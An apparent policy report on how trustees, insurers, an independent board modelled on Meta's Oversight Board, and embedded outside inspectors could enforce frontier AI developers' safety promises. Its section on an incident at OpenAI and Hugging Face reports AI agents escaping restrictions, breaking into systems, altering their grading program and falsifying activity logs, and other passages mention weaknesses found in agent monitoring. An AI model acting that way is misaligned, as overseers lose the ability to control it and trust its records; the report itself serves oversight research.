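Trout favours making developers liable for certain catastrophes even if nobody can prove carelessness. Under negligence law, courts often compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry. An insurer that covered every developer might prefer to keep the industry's standards low, because higher standards would make its other clients easier to sue. Liability without proof of fault removes this reason for keeping standards low and leaves less to dispute in court. In the example, it would give the developer a stronger reason to buy the safeguard. It would do little to strengthen the insurer's own incentive, because the insurer would still pay no more than $500 million.

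Governments could also make insurance compulsory. Trout warns that a broad requirement for modest cover, such as $100 million, would achieve little. Insurers would exclude catastrophes from their policies, and the largest companies would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent, and so would in effect inspect themselves.

Trout proposes a narrower and more demanding rule. It would apply only to the few most advanced developers and require at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from a financially strong insurer that is not a captive. That is far more cover than developers are known to have. Even so, the safeguard in the example would save an insurer with a $2 billion limit only $10 million, half of the safeguard's cost. Trout also expects ordinary insurers to stop offering such cover much beyond $500 million.

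He therefore wants to pool the risk. Developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could make insurance companies share the risk through a joint underwriting association. The American nuclear industry uses both kinds of arrangement.

A pool has an advantage when one piece of research can make every member safer. Suppose the $20 million safeguard is a testing method that five developers can share, and that each has the risk in the example and $2 billion of cover. The pool would save $50 million a year, so it would have good reason to pay for the method. The advantage disappears if each developer has to spend its own $20 million.

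Members of a mutual insurer pay for one another's accidents, which gives them a reason to watch one another. But they also own the insurer that inspects them. Trout argues that a mutual is independent enough because no single member controls its board. That helps if one reckless developer wants lower standards, but not if all the members want them.

### Insurance for businesses that use AI

Most AI insurance on sale is for businesses that use AI or build products on other companies' models. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers were specialising. Munich Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), emphasises cover for models whose performance declines as real conditions drift from the training data, which it has offered since 2018. Armilla, a start-up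 with backing from the Lloyd's of London market, emphasises cover for false answers and wider liability. HSB, a Munich Re company that began by inspecting and insuring steam boilers, also sells AI cover.

Leung and colleagues relied on public material, much of it marketing, so they may overstate what insurers would pay. The market is still growing. Cowbell plans to start selling a policy in January 2027 to small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks with little supervision. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* lists agents exceeding their authority or exposing data among the events the policy covers.

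AIUC, Trout's employer, comes closest to the kind of private regulation that Ben-Shahar and Logue describe. It publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and ties certification to insurance. An agent that passes an audit against the standard can earn a certificate, which its seller can show to nervous customers, and the insurer can use the audit to set a price. The audit covers the agent that a business sells or uses, not a developer's decision to release the underlying model.

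Other insurers are withdrawing from AI risks. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate liability policies, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions but wanted the option for the future.

In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most US commercial insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation arising from generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that the other two are narrower, with CG 40 48 applying to defamation and similar claims and CG 35 08 to injuries and damage from products and completed work. Bloomberg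 Law reports that by the middle of the year insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states.

A filing gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion, so the number does not measure how many businesses have lost cover. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) argues that many AI losses still fall under traditional policies. A policy that expressly covers AI may still pay much less than its headline limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of $5 million of cyber cover that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim.

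Insurers especially fear many losses at once. They can usually pay for one client's fire with the premiums of the many clients who had no fire. But if thousands of businesses rely on the same model, one fault could harm them all on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. He did not think they could price a fault that led to thousands of claims because it was in a widely used model. Some policies now exclude such an event.

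This fear could give the insurers of ordinary businesses a strong interest in how developers test their models. Together they might have more money at stake than the developer's own insurer. But they have no contract with the developer, so they have no right to audit it. They can only ask their clients to get evidence from the developer, or refuse to cover the model.

### What cover frontier developers have

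OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»* adds that Aon helped to arrange the cover and that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive insurer. These details came from unnamed people and are now a year old. Anthropic was using some of its own money at the time to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement, five times OpenAI's reported cover.

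The biggest developers also have ordinary business policies, including general liability and cyber insurance. These policies cap the payout on each claim, and Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They may help with a lawsuit over a chatbot's bad advice but leave a developer uninsured for the disasters that its safety commitments are meant to prevent.

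George Lewin-Smith of the AI insurer Testudo told the Hindustan Times that developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Munich Re's policy for model errors covers at most $50 million. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warned investors in the registration statement for its listing that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

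The terms of these policies are mostly private, so outsiders cannot tell whether any insurer has the right to inspect an unreleased model or has ever asked for a change to one. Some insurers may already inspect models rigorously, but there is no public evidence that they do.

### Applying insurance to the example promise

Suppose an insurer writes the example promise into its policy and requires 30 days' notice before the developer releases any model that crosses the danger threshold. The insurer's engineers visit the developer and find that nobody has run the tests, so the insurer tells the developer that it will not cover the model.

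The developer can release its product without the cover. A company worth more than a trillion dollars might give up $300 million of cover to launch a major product ahead of a rival. Suspending all of its policies would hurt it more, because business customers may insist that their suppliers have insurance. But the insurer would then lose the premiums, and perhaps the client, to enforce a promise meant to prevent a loss that its policies may already exclude.

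If the model then causes harm, the insurer can refuse to pay. A rich developer would have to compensate the victims itself, which is a real penalty. But if a poorer one went bankrupt, its victims would lose compensation because it had broken its promise. Some compulsory motor insurance schemes avoid this by requiring the insurer to pay the victim and letting it recover the money from the driver afterwards. A compulsory AI policy could do the same.

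The insurers of the developer's customers might be able to apply more pressure. Some of their policies cover only named models, so they could refuse to cover a new model until the developer published its test results, and the developer would then lose sales. They would first have to agree on which tests matter. But many are now preparing to exclude generative AI altogether, whether or not anyone has tested the model.

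## The case for an independent board that rules on decisions

An independent board could announce whether a developer broke its word. Trustees can replace directors and insurers can refuse to pay, but neither has the job of issuing such a ruling. The board would compare a disputed decision with the company's published rules and give reasons for its conclusion. Since 2020, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has paid for the largest experiment of this kind, the Oversight Board, which decides whether the company was right to remove particular posts or leave them up.

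### Why a company might listen

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, once had the final say over every post on his platforms. He created the Oversight Board because he thought Facebook should not make "so many important decisions about free expression and safety" alone, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*.

The law professor Kate Klonick followed Facebook's staff while they designed its Oversight Board. In *The Facebook Oversight Board* (2020), she argued the board could give users a part in governing a private platform and a right to a proper procedure when the platform acts against them. A board that hears cases in public makes the company name the rule it applied and explain how the rule fits the facts. If the company later treats a similar case differently, critics can cite the first ruling against it.

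The board makes much the same argument for itself. In its five-year report, quoted by Social Media Today, it claims to have brought "transparency, reasoning and a human rights perspective" to decisions that Meta used to make in private. Klonick told Platformer, in *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, that campaigners with a complaint used to have to find someone who knew someone at Facebook, and that the board gives them one public place to take it.

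A board can also settle what a vague promise in a developer's safety framework means, and its ruling can guide later cases. Trustees and insurers may form their own view, but they have no reason to publish it.

### How Meta built its board

Facebook put the board's money in a separate trust in October 2019. Like Anthropic's trust, it is a purpose trust under Delaware law, but it holds money, while Anthropic's holds voting stock. Thomas, Duda and Maurer (2019) call it a creative use of Delaware's permissive trust law. The trustees own a company that runs the board's operations. The deed, Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), bars Facebook from revoking the trust but imposes no general duty on it to add money. The trust so far as funding is concerned protects the board's current budget from an angry chief executive much better than its budget several years from now.

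A charter sets out the board's powers. A majority of the individual trustees can amend it, but only with the consent of both Meta and a majority of the board's members. Meta therefore cannot rewrite the charter alone, but it can block any change the board wants.

Facebook picked a small first group of board members, who helped pick others. After that, according to Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), the board would take the lead in choosing new members and the trustees would formally appoint them. Meta says it cannot fire board members, and that its former employees, current employees and current employees' spouses cannot serve.

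A case starts when a user who has lost an appeal inside Meta goes to the board, or when Meta refers a question. A committee of board members selects a few cases. The board then publishes a description of each one and invites comments for two weeks. A panel of five members reviews the case, can question Meta, and sends its decision to the full board for approval before publication. An early Oversight Board timetable allowed up to 90 days for this process, starting from Meta's final decision. In an emergency, the board can rule within days.

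The board's rulings on posts bind Meta. The charter, as quoted in FIPP's *6 questions about Facebook’s planned oversight body*, makes an exception only where carrying out a ruling "could violate the law". The trust deed has weaker wording, under which the company and its platforms "intend to follow" the board's content decisions. Before treating identical posts in a similar context the same way, Meta considers whether doing so is technically and operationally feasible.

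The board also recommends changes to Meta's rules and systems, and Meta can ask it for a broader policy advisory opinion. Meta must respond publicly within 60 days, originally 30 according to the legal publication Lawfare, but it does not have to follow the advice. The board can order Meta to restore one post, but it can only suggest that Meta change the rule that led to thousands of similar removals.

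### The board's record

In 2024 the board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Thirty-one of the decisions were summary decisions, which the board issues when Meta changes its mind after the board has selected a case. Meta had admitted an error in almost half the cases before the board ruled. In its first 20 decisions, up to the end of 2021, the board overturned Meta 14 times. These figures don't reliably show how often Meta makes mistakes, because the board chooses difficult cases.

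Appeals Centre Europe, which the Oversight Board's trust helped to fund, takes more cases than the Board, but its decisions are not binding. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes between users and several platforms in the year to March 2026. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the content. RTÉ reports that by the end of August 2025, Meta had carried out only about half of the decisions against it that it had answered.

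Most of the Oversight Board's wider influence comes from its recommendations. The Board advertises that Meta has implemented, is making progress on or already follows 74% of them, but its own breakdown from August 2025 is less favorable.

| Status of the board's 317 recommendations | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
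| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reports that it has done this or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined, in some cases after a feasibility study | 46 | 15% |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

Outsiders can verify at least partial implementation for about a third of recommendations. Meta's own figures also show a lot of unfinished work. Of the 89 recommendations in an appendix to its report for the second half of 2025, Meta marked 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long-term. These categories cover all but two of the recommendations.

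Some of the adopted recommendations affected many people. Meta began to label AI-generated content in May 2024, after the board criticised its handling of an altered video of President Biden. Over 29 days that October, Facebook users viewed more than 360 million labelled items. Meta also relaxed its blanket ban on using the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", for people it considers dangerous. The board's data team then found that the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5%. The team had no comparison group, so events in the Middle East may explain some of the rise.

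### Donald Trump's suspension

On 6 January 2021, Facebook removed two posts in which President Trump praised the rioters storming the US Capitol. It blocked him for a day and then indefinitely. Two weeks later it asked the board whether it had been right to do so.

In May, the board agreed that the posts had broken Facebook's rules and justified a suspension, but it found no penalty like an indefinite ban in those rules. It wrote that "Facebook seeks to avoid its responsibilities" by imposing one and then asking the board to resolve the matter. It gave the company six months to choose a penalty consistent with its treatment of other users.

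In June Facebook published a scale of penalties for public figures during unrest and suspended Trump for two years. Meta let him back in early 2023. Two years later, with Trump in office again, it agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the ban.

Platformer complains that the board "punted" the decision back to Meta. The board had some reason for restraint, since its job was to apply the company's rules and it would have had to invent a penalty itself. It also got the company to write down a rule that the company had been improvising. But Meta wrote the new rule and chose the penalty, so the board's most famous ruling left the outcome up to the company.

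Facebook also declined to answer seven of the board's 46 questions and answered two others only in part. One unanswered question was whether its platform's design had made Trump's posts more visible. The board could publish the refusal but could not compel an answer.

### The information Meta withheld about cross-check

Facebook's cross-check programme gave posts by politicians, celebrities and other important users extra review before the company removed them. Facebook referred the Trump case to the board without mentioning cross-check, and brought it up only after the board asked whether Trump's account had gone through the ordinary process. The board then recommended that Facebook explain cross-check to the public, and the company replied that the programme affected only a small number of decisions.

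In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the programme had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020, citing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. The board announced that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming", and the company admitted that it should not have used the phrase about a small number of decisions. Facebook then asked the board for an advisory opinion on the whole programme.

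The board did not publish that opinion until December 2022. It concluded that Meta had built cross-check more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights. Meta took more than five days on average to decide on a post from a user on its lists, and the post could stay up in the meantime even if it broke the rules. In 2019, for example, the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of a woman without her consent, and tens of millions of people saw them before Facebook took them down. Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the board's 32 recommendations at least in part, but refused to mark publicly which accounts had special protection.

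The board handled the review well once it had the facts. But it learned the size of the programme from a newspaper, which got it from a whistleblower. A board that depends on the company for its evidence can spend months ruling without knowing that the evidence is incomplete.

### The policy changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, shortly before Trump returned to office, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech. Zuckerberg reportedly led the changes himself after meeting Trump. Meta had sometimes asked the board to advise on major policies, but Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports that it did not consult the board about these changes.

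The board at first welcomed Meta's plan to revise its approach to fact-checking. In April it was much more critical, and said Meta had announced the changes "hastily". The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the board asked Meta to study the changes' effects in countries in crisis. The board also wanted a report every six months on Community Notes, the system of user-written corrections that had replaced the fact-checkers. On the same day, a divided board let Meta leave up two disputed posts about transgender people.

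According to Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Meta later asked the board for advice on whether to take Community Notes to other countries. The board therefore had some influence over how the new policy spread, but no say in whether Meta adopted it. Meta kept every binding promise it made to the board, because none of them stopped it from rewriting the rules the board applies. AI developers have the same freedom, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its pledge to pause.

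### Funding, and the board's interest in AI

Meta committed $130 million to the board at its launch and $150 million in 2022, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. Later contributions have been smaller. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cites sources who said that in 2026 Meta cut the board's funding significantly, signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members that it might stop paying after that. They also said that Meta was referring fewer cases. In May the board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money from Meta would secure the board's work through 2028. But Quartz, citing Engadget, noted that Meta had handed over only half of the smaller sum meant for 2028.

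AI companies could in principle also fund the board. Some have privately told the board that they would be open to working with it, according to Engadget's source, and board member Suzanne Nossel has argued publicly that Anthropic's Claude needs the kind of oversight the board gives Meta. But the board's legal documents would have to change first, and Meta would have to agree. The board and Meta began discussing this in autumn 2025, and by April 2026 Meta had not said whether it would agree. Its hesitation is understandable, because it competes with these companies and board members have heard a lot about its internal systems. An industry that wanted one board for several developers would be better off not letting the first developer to join veto the others.

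The board has meanwhile tested AI models without formal powers, and the companies that make them don't have to respond. It put politically sensitive requests to ten models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that the models were more likely to discourage protest against governments that restrict speech.

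The board does have power over how Meta handles AI content. In September 2026, it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a fake video of a British local politician that contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, 2026). It also called Meta's rules for such fakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, 2026). The decision requires Meta to remove the video but not to change its rules.

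### What the critics say

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, thinks courts are the wrong model for this work. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she argues that platforms make so many decisions that the important choices are in the system's design, such as how much error to allow in an automated filter. Someone who reviews individual posts afterwards will correct very few mistakes and may never see those choices.

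Carozza largely agrees. He told Platformer that it had always been "a little bit of a fiction" that rulings on single posts mean much on their own, and that the board has to connect them to wider problems. The board does this through its recommendations and advisory opinions, and it has now taken up the issue of Meta disabling whole accounts. But this wider work mostly produces advice, which Meta can decline.

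Douek's objection is weaker for AI releases. Meta makes millions of decisions a day, but a developer releases only a few major models a year, so a board could examine all of them. The objection is stronger for earlier choices, such as which dangerous abilities to test for, because a board that sees only the final decision could miss them.

Other critics find the board slow and timid. Some rulings have taken most of a year. Platformer also points to the board's silence in 2025 after reports that Meta's policies had let chatbots engage in "sensual" role play with children. Carozza accepted that the board had room to speak more generally, and thought imitating a court had held it back. Klonick suspects that pay is another reason, because for many members the job is "a very nice paycheck". She reluctantly gives the board a C, but would still have created it. Dawn reports that the board admitted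 to frustrations in its five-year review.

### Advisory boards at Google and Axon

The board looks more secure than two others that could only advise. On 26 March 2019, Google announced an eight-member external council on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google abolished the council on 4 April, before it had held a meeting. Google needed nobody's consent because the council had no charter or money of its own.

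Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had more success at first. It set up an AI ethics board in 2018, and the following year it took the board's advice not to put facial recognition on its cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a trial of police drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, responded by announcing that the company would develop Taser drones to protect schools. Nine of the twelve board members resigned, and Smith paused the project.

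The resignations probably did more to stop the drones than the vote. But board members can resign en masse only once, and afterwards the company has fewer critics inside. Members of Meta's Oversight Board can rule against the company and stay on for the next case.

### Applying a board to the example promise

Suppose a developer gives a similar board binding power over the example promise. The developer plans to release a model that has crossed the danger threshold, and it claims to have tested the named safeguards. The tests took two days, and one safeguard failed. The board is well suited to deciding whether the developer has kept its promise. If it rules that the safeguards must also pass their tests, every later release has to meet that standard.

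The board could rule only if someone brought it a case. Meta's board hears from users who notice that a post has been removed, but hardly anyone outside a developer knows about an unreleased model. The developer would therefore have to refer every model that comes near the threshold, and its employees would need a way to refer any it left out. The board would also have to apply the version of the promise in force when the case began, or the developer could amend it during the hearing.

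A 90-day deadline is also awkward when a rival may release a model next week. The board has the authority to stop a release only if the developer must wait for its ruling. Waiting costs the developer money, which gives it a strong reason to send the evidence quickly. If the developer may instead go ahead unless the board objects in time, it gains by answering questions slowly. The board would need a short timetable, perhaps 30 days from receipt of the full test results, and enough technical staff to meet it.

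Much of the evidence would be secret. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may itself contain dangerous instructions, so the board could not invite public comment on it or publish all its reasons. It could publish the result, the vote and an edited explanation, but outsiders would have to take more on trust, which would weaken the board's main source of influence. Missing evidence would be an even bigger problem. Appeals Centre Europe had decided only 29 of more than 340 eligible YouTube disputes by August 2025, because YouTube had sent it no content. An AI board should be able to treat missing test results as a failed test, and inspectors working inside the developer could check the results it does receive.

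Finally, the board would have to get the decision right the first time. Meta can restore a post that it wrongly removed. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but this doesn't undo the harm already done, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. The developer should therefore have to prove that it kept its promise, and a tied vote should block the release. In the Trump case, Meta's Oversight Board found the company's rules too vague and gave it six months to fix them. A board overseeing an AI developer could do the same only if the model stayed unreleased in the meantime.

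## The case for outside inspectors with power to stop work

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. These embedded evaluators could learn things that trustees, insurers and oversight boards often miss. For example, they could find out that nobody has tested a safeguard without relying on a whistleblower. But seeing a problem doesn't mean they can stop it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) found no developer that had described who outside the company can stop anything.

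### The first embedded evaluators

Anthropic first named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

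In October Anthropic gave extensive access to METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do and how they might go wrong. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

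Anthropic gives its other evaluators less information. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will receive more information than SecureBio and will be able to publish without approval.

METR's terms at Anthropic are much better than those it had elsewhere a few months earlier. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relationships with companies had made it less willing to challenge their redactions.

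OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws mainly on the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers | Whether models try to undermine their own controls | Six people for four months, who can interview only authorised staff |
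| Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings | Training runs, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce, which builds tools for overseeing AI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

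Apollo can examine relevant code, training data and unfinished models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

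Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale researchers had warned that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

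Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments, which may produce valuable research, but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A contractual enforcer has to check for that compliance.

The OpenAI pilots with Apollo and Transluce will expire unless OpenAI agrees to extend them. It already intends to give Transluce about eight more weeks in early 2027. Anthropic promised permanent access, but it is unclear from press accounts who can end its agreement with METR or on what grounds. If Anthropic can end the agreement at will, it could cut off METR's access over a report it dislikes.

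### What an audit can establish

In the full inspection described by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*, an auditor would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare the developer's systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It would examine the whole company, because bad management can undo the benefits of good tests.

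The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit can justify. At Level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At Level 2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for all frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At Levels 3 and 4, auditors would take even less on trust, but these levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

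Only an auditor at the fourth level could rule out serious deception by the developer. Today's auditors can compare a test report with the underlying records and question the people who ran the test, but they cannot rule out that managers hid a worse result. Their findings can also go out of date within days or weeks as the developer changes its models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to conduct a new review after a major release or a serious incident.

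Deeper audits need more access. Depending on the level of audit, auditors might see a model's internal workings, its training process, governance records and how the company allocated its computing power. They would also interview staff. Several of the proposal's many authors work for METR, Apollo, Transluce or AIUC, organisations that could gain from more auditing, although listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

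Inspectors also need access before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise during training or internal use. It also misses risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as gaps in its monitoring of the places where it runs a model.

An enforcer needs only the access required to check a given promise. To check the example promise, inspectors need much the same access as an insurer's engineers would, including the freedom to talk with staff. Anthropic's refusal to show METR its model architecture probably would not matter much here, but OpenAI's restrictions on interviews could matter a great deal, because the staff who should have run a test are the first to know it was skipped.

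### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing escaped their restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing the individual steps. OpenAI later invited two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three investigators first had two days on site and then returned twice, for a total of six days.

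The investigators published an independent account of what had happened, which outsiders could not have done from OpenAI's announcements alone. However, the volume of material meant they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they rated as "significantly worse" than those of human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said there were no good ways yet to understand what many AI agents are doing when they act together. The team could describe much of the agents' behaviour, but could not read everything closely enough to be confident it had missed nothing important.

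An inspector who arrives after an incident may find the records unreliable, because the model may have changed them. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a brief by a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly, report that the agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. In October METR urged developers to treat the tools that record AI behaviour as critical to security, because AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour.

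An embedded evaluator might have noticed the problem sooner. But some OpenAI engineers, who had at least as much access as any outsider would have had, saw unauthorised traffic in May, and the company did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An inspector whose only job is to follow up such signs may do better than an engineer with a deadline, but would still have to know which of thousands of odd events deserved attention.

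Small teams do seem able to answer narrower questions. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents after attacking it for three weeks. In the spring, a single METR employee had spent three weeks on similar work at Anthropic, with similar results. This is encouraging for proposals to have inspectors check specific promises, though finding weaknesses is easier than proving that none remain.

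### Why an evaluator is not a supervisor

Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the examiners whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison shows that Anthropic left out the independence and powers of a bank supervisor. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, in steps the bank knows in advance, and can freeze a product or block a dividend if necessary. An evaluator can investigate, warn and perhaps publish, but the developer decides what to do about the findings. Rosenbacke and colleagues would call an evaluator a "supervisor" only if it could also make the developer stop.

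The proposed supervisors would work inside each developer with an employee's access. Participating developers would pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no developer directly paid its own supervisors. A supervisor with a concern would first take it to a named senior person at the developer, then to the board, and finally to the independent body. Each step would have a time limit, to prevent managers from delaying until after the release.

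The supervisor could stop only actions on a short, published list. The suggested list covers starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of ability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment. A named person who does not report to the chief executive would hold this power.

The contract would need to specify how much evidence justifies a stop and how long it lasts. In an emergency the supervisor could impose a short stop, but only the independent body could extend it. The developer would have the right to a fast appeal, and anyone who overrode a stop would have to give their name and reasons for publication. The supervisor would also record decisions not to act, so that others could review them.

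The collapse of Credit Suisse in 2023 explains this last rule. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers, used many of them and had worried about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest power. Supervisors can become afraid to act, especially when a stop would be expensive and the danger is uncertain. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to state publicly whether anyone has used or tested the stop under independent observation. A test could reveal, for example, that nobody on duty knows how to suspend a release.

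The inspectors' power to stop work would take effect only after a set number of developers had signed, as with some treaties. This would address Anthropic's complaint that a developer that pauses alone falls behind. But a few reluctant companies could keep the rules from ever taking effect, and holdouts could carry on even once the rules were in force. A low threshold would let the system start sooner but leave its first members more exposed to competition.

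Rosenbacke and colleagues describe all this as a later stage. For now they ask developers only to publish who can stop what, which any developer could do alone. They leave open how many developers must sign, how long an emergency stop should last and where the thresholds should be. The independent body does not exist. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

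Outside inspectors with power to stop work have a private precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, inspected its members when rumours spread. It published what it found and could suspend or expel a bank that failed the inspection. Expulsion was a serious penalty because banks needed the clearing house to do business with one another. AI developers have no association that they need in this way. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, customers and cloud companies could apply similar pressure by refusing to deal with unsupervised developers.

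### Leaks, delays and mistaken stops

Developers worry that inspectors will leak valuable secrets. Reuters reported that this worry led Anthropic and OpenAI to seek significant control over what evaluators could publish. The worry is legitimate. In two incidents in 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Developers can reduce the danger by showing the most sensitive material to only a few inspectors. Financial auditors and security testers already handle confidential information under strict terms. The hardest cases involve a detail of the training method that is both a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk. Inspectors should be able to act on such evidence even if they can never publish it.

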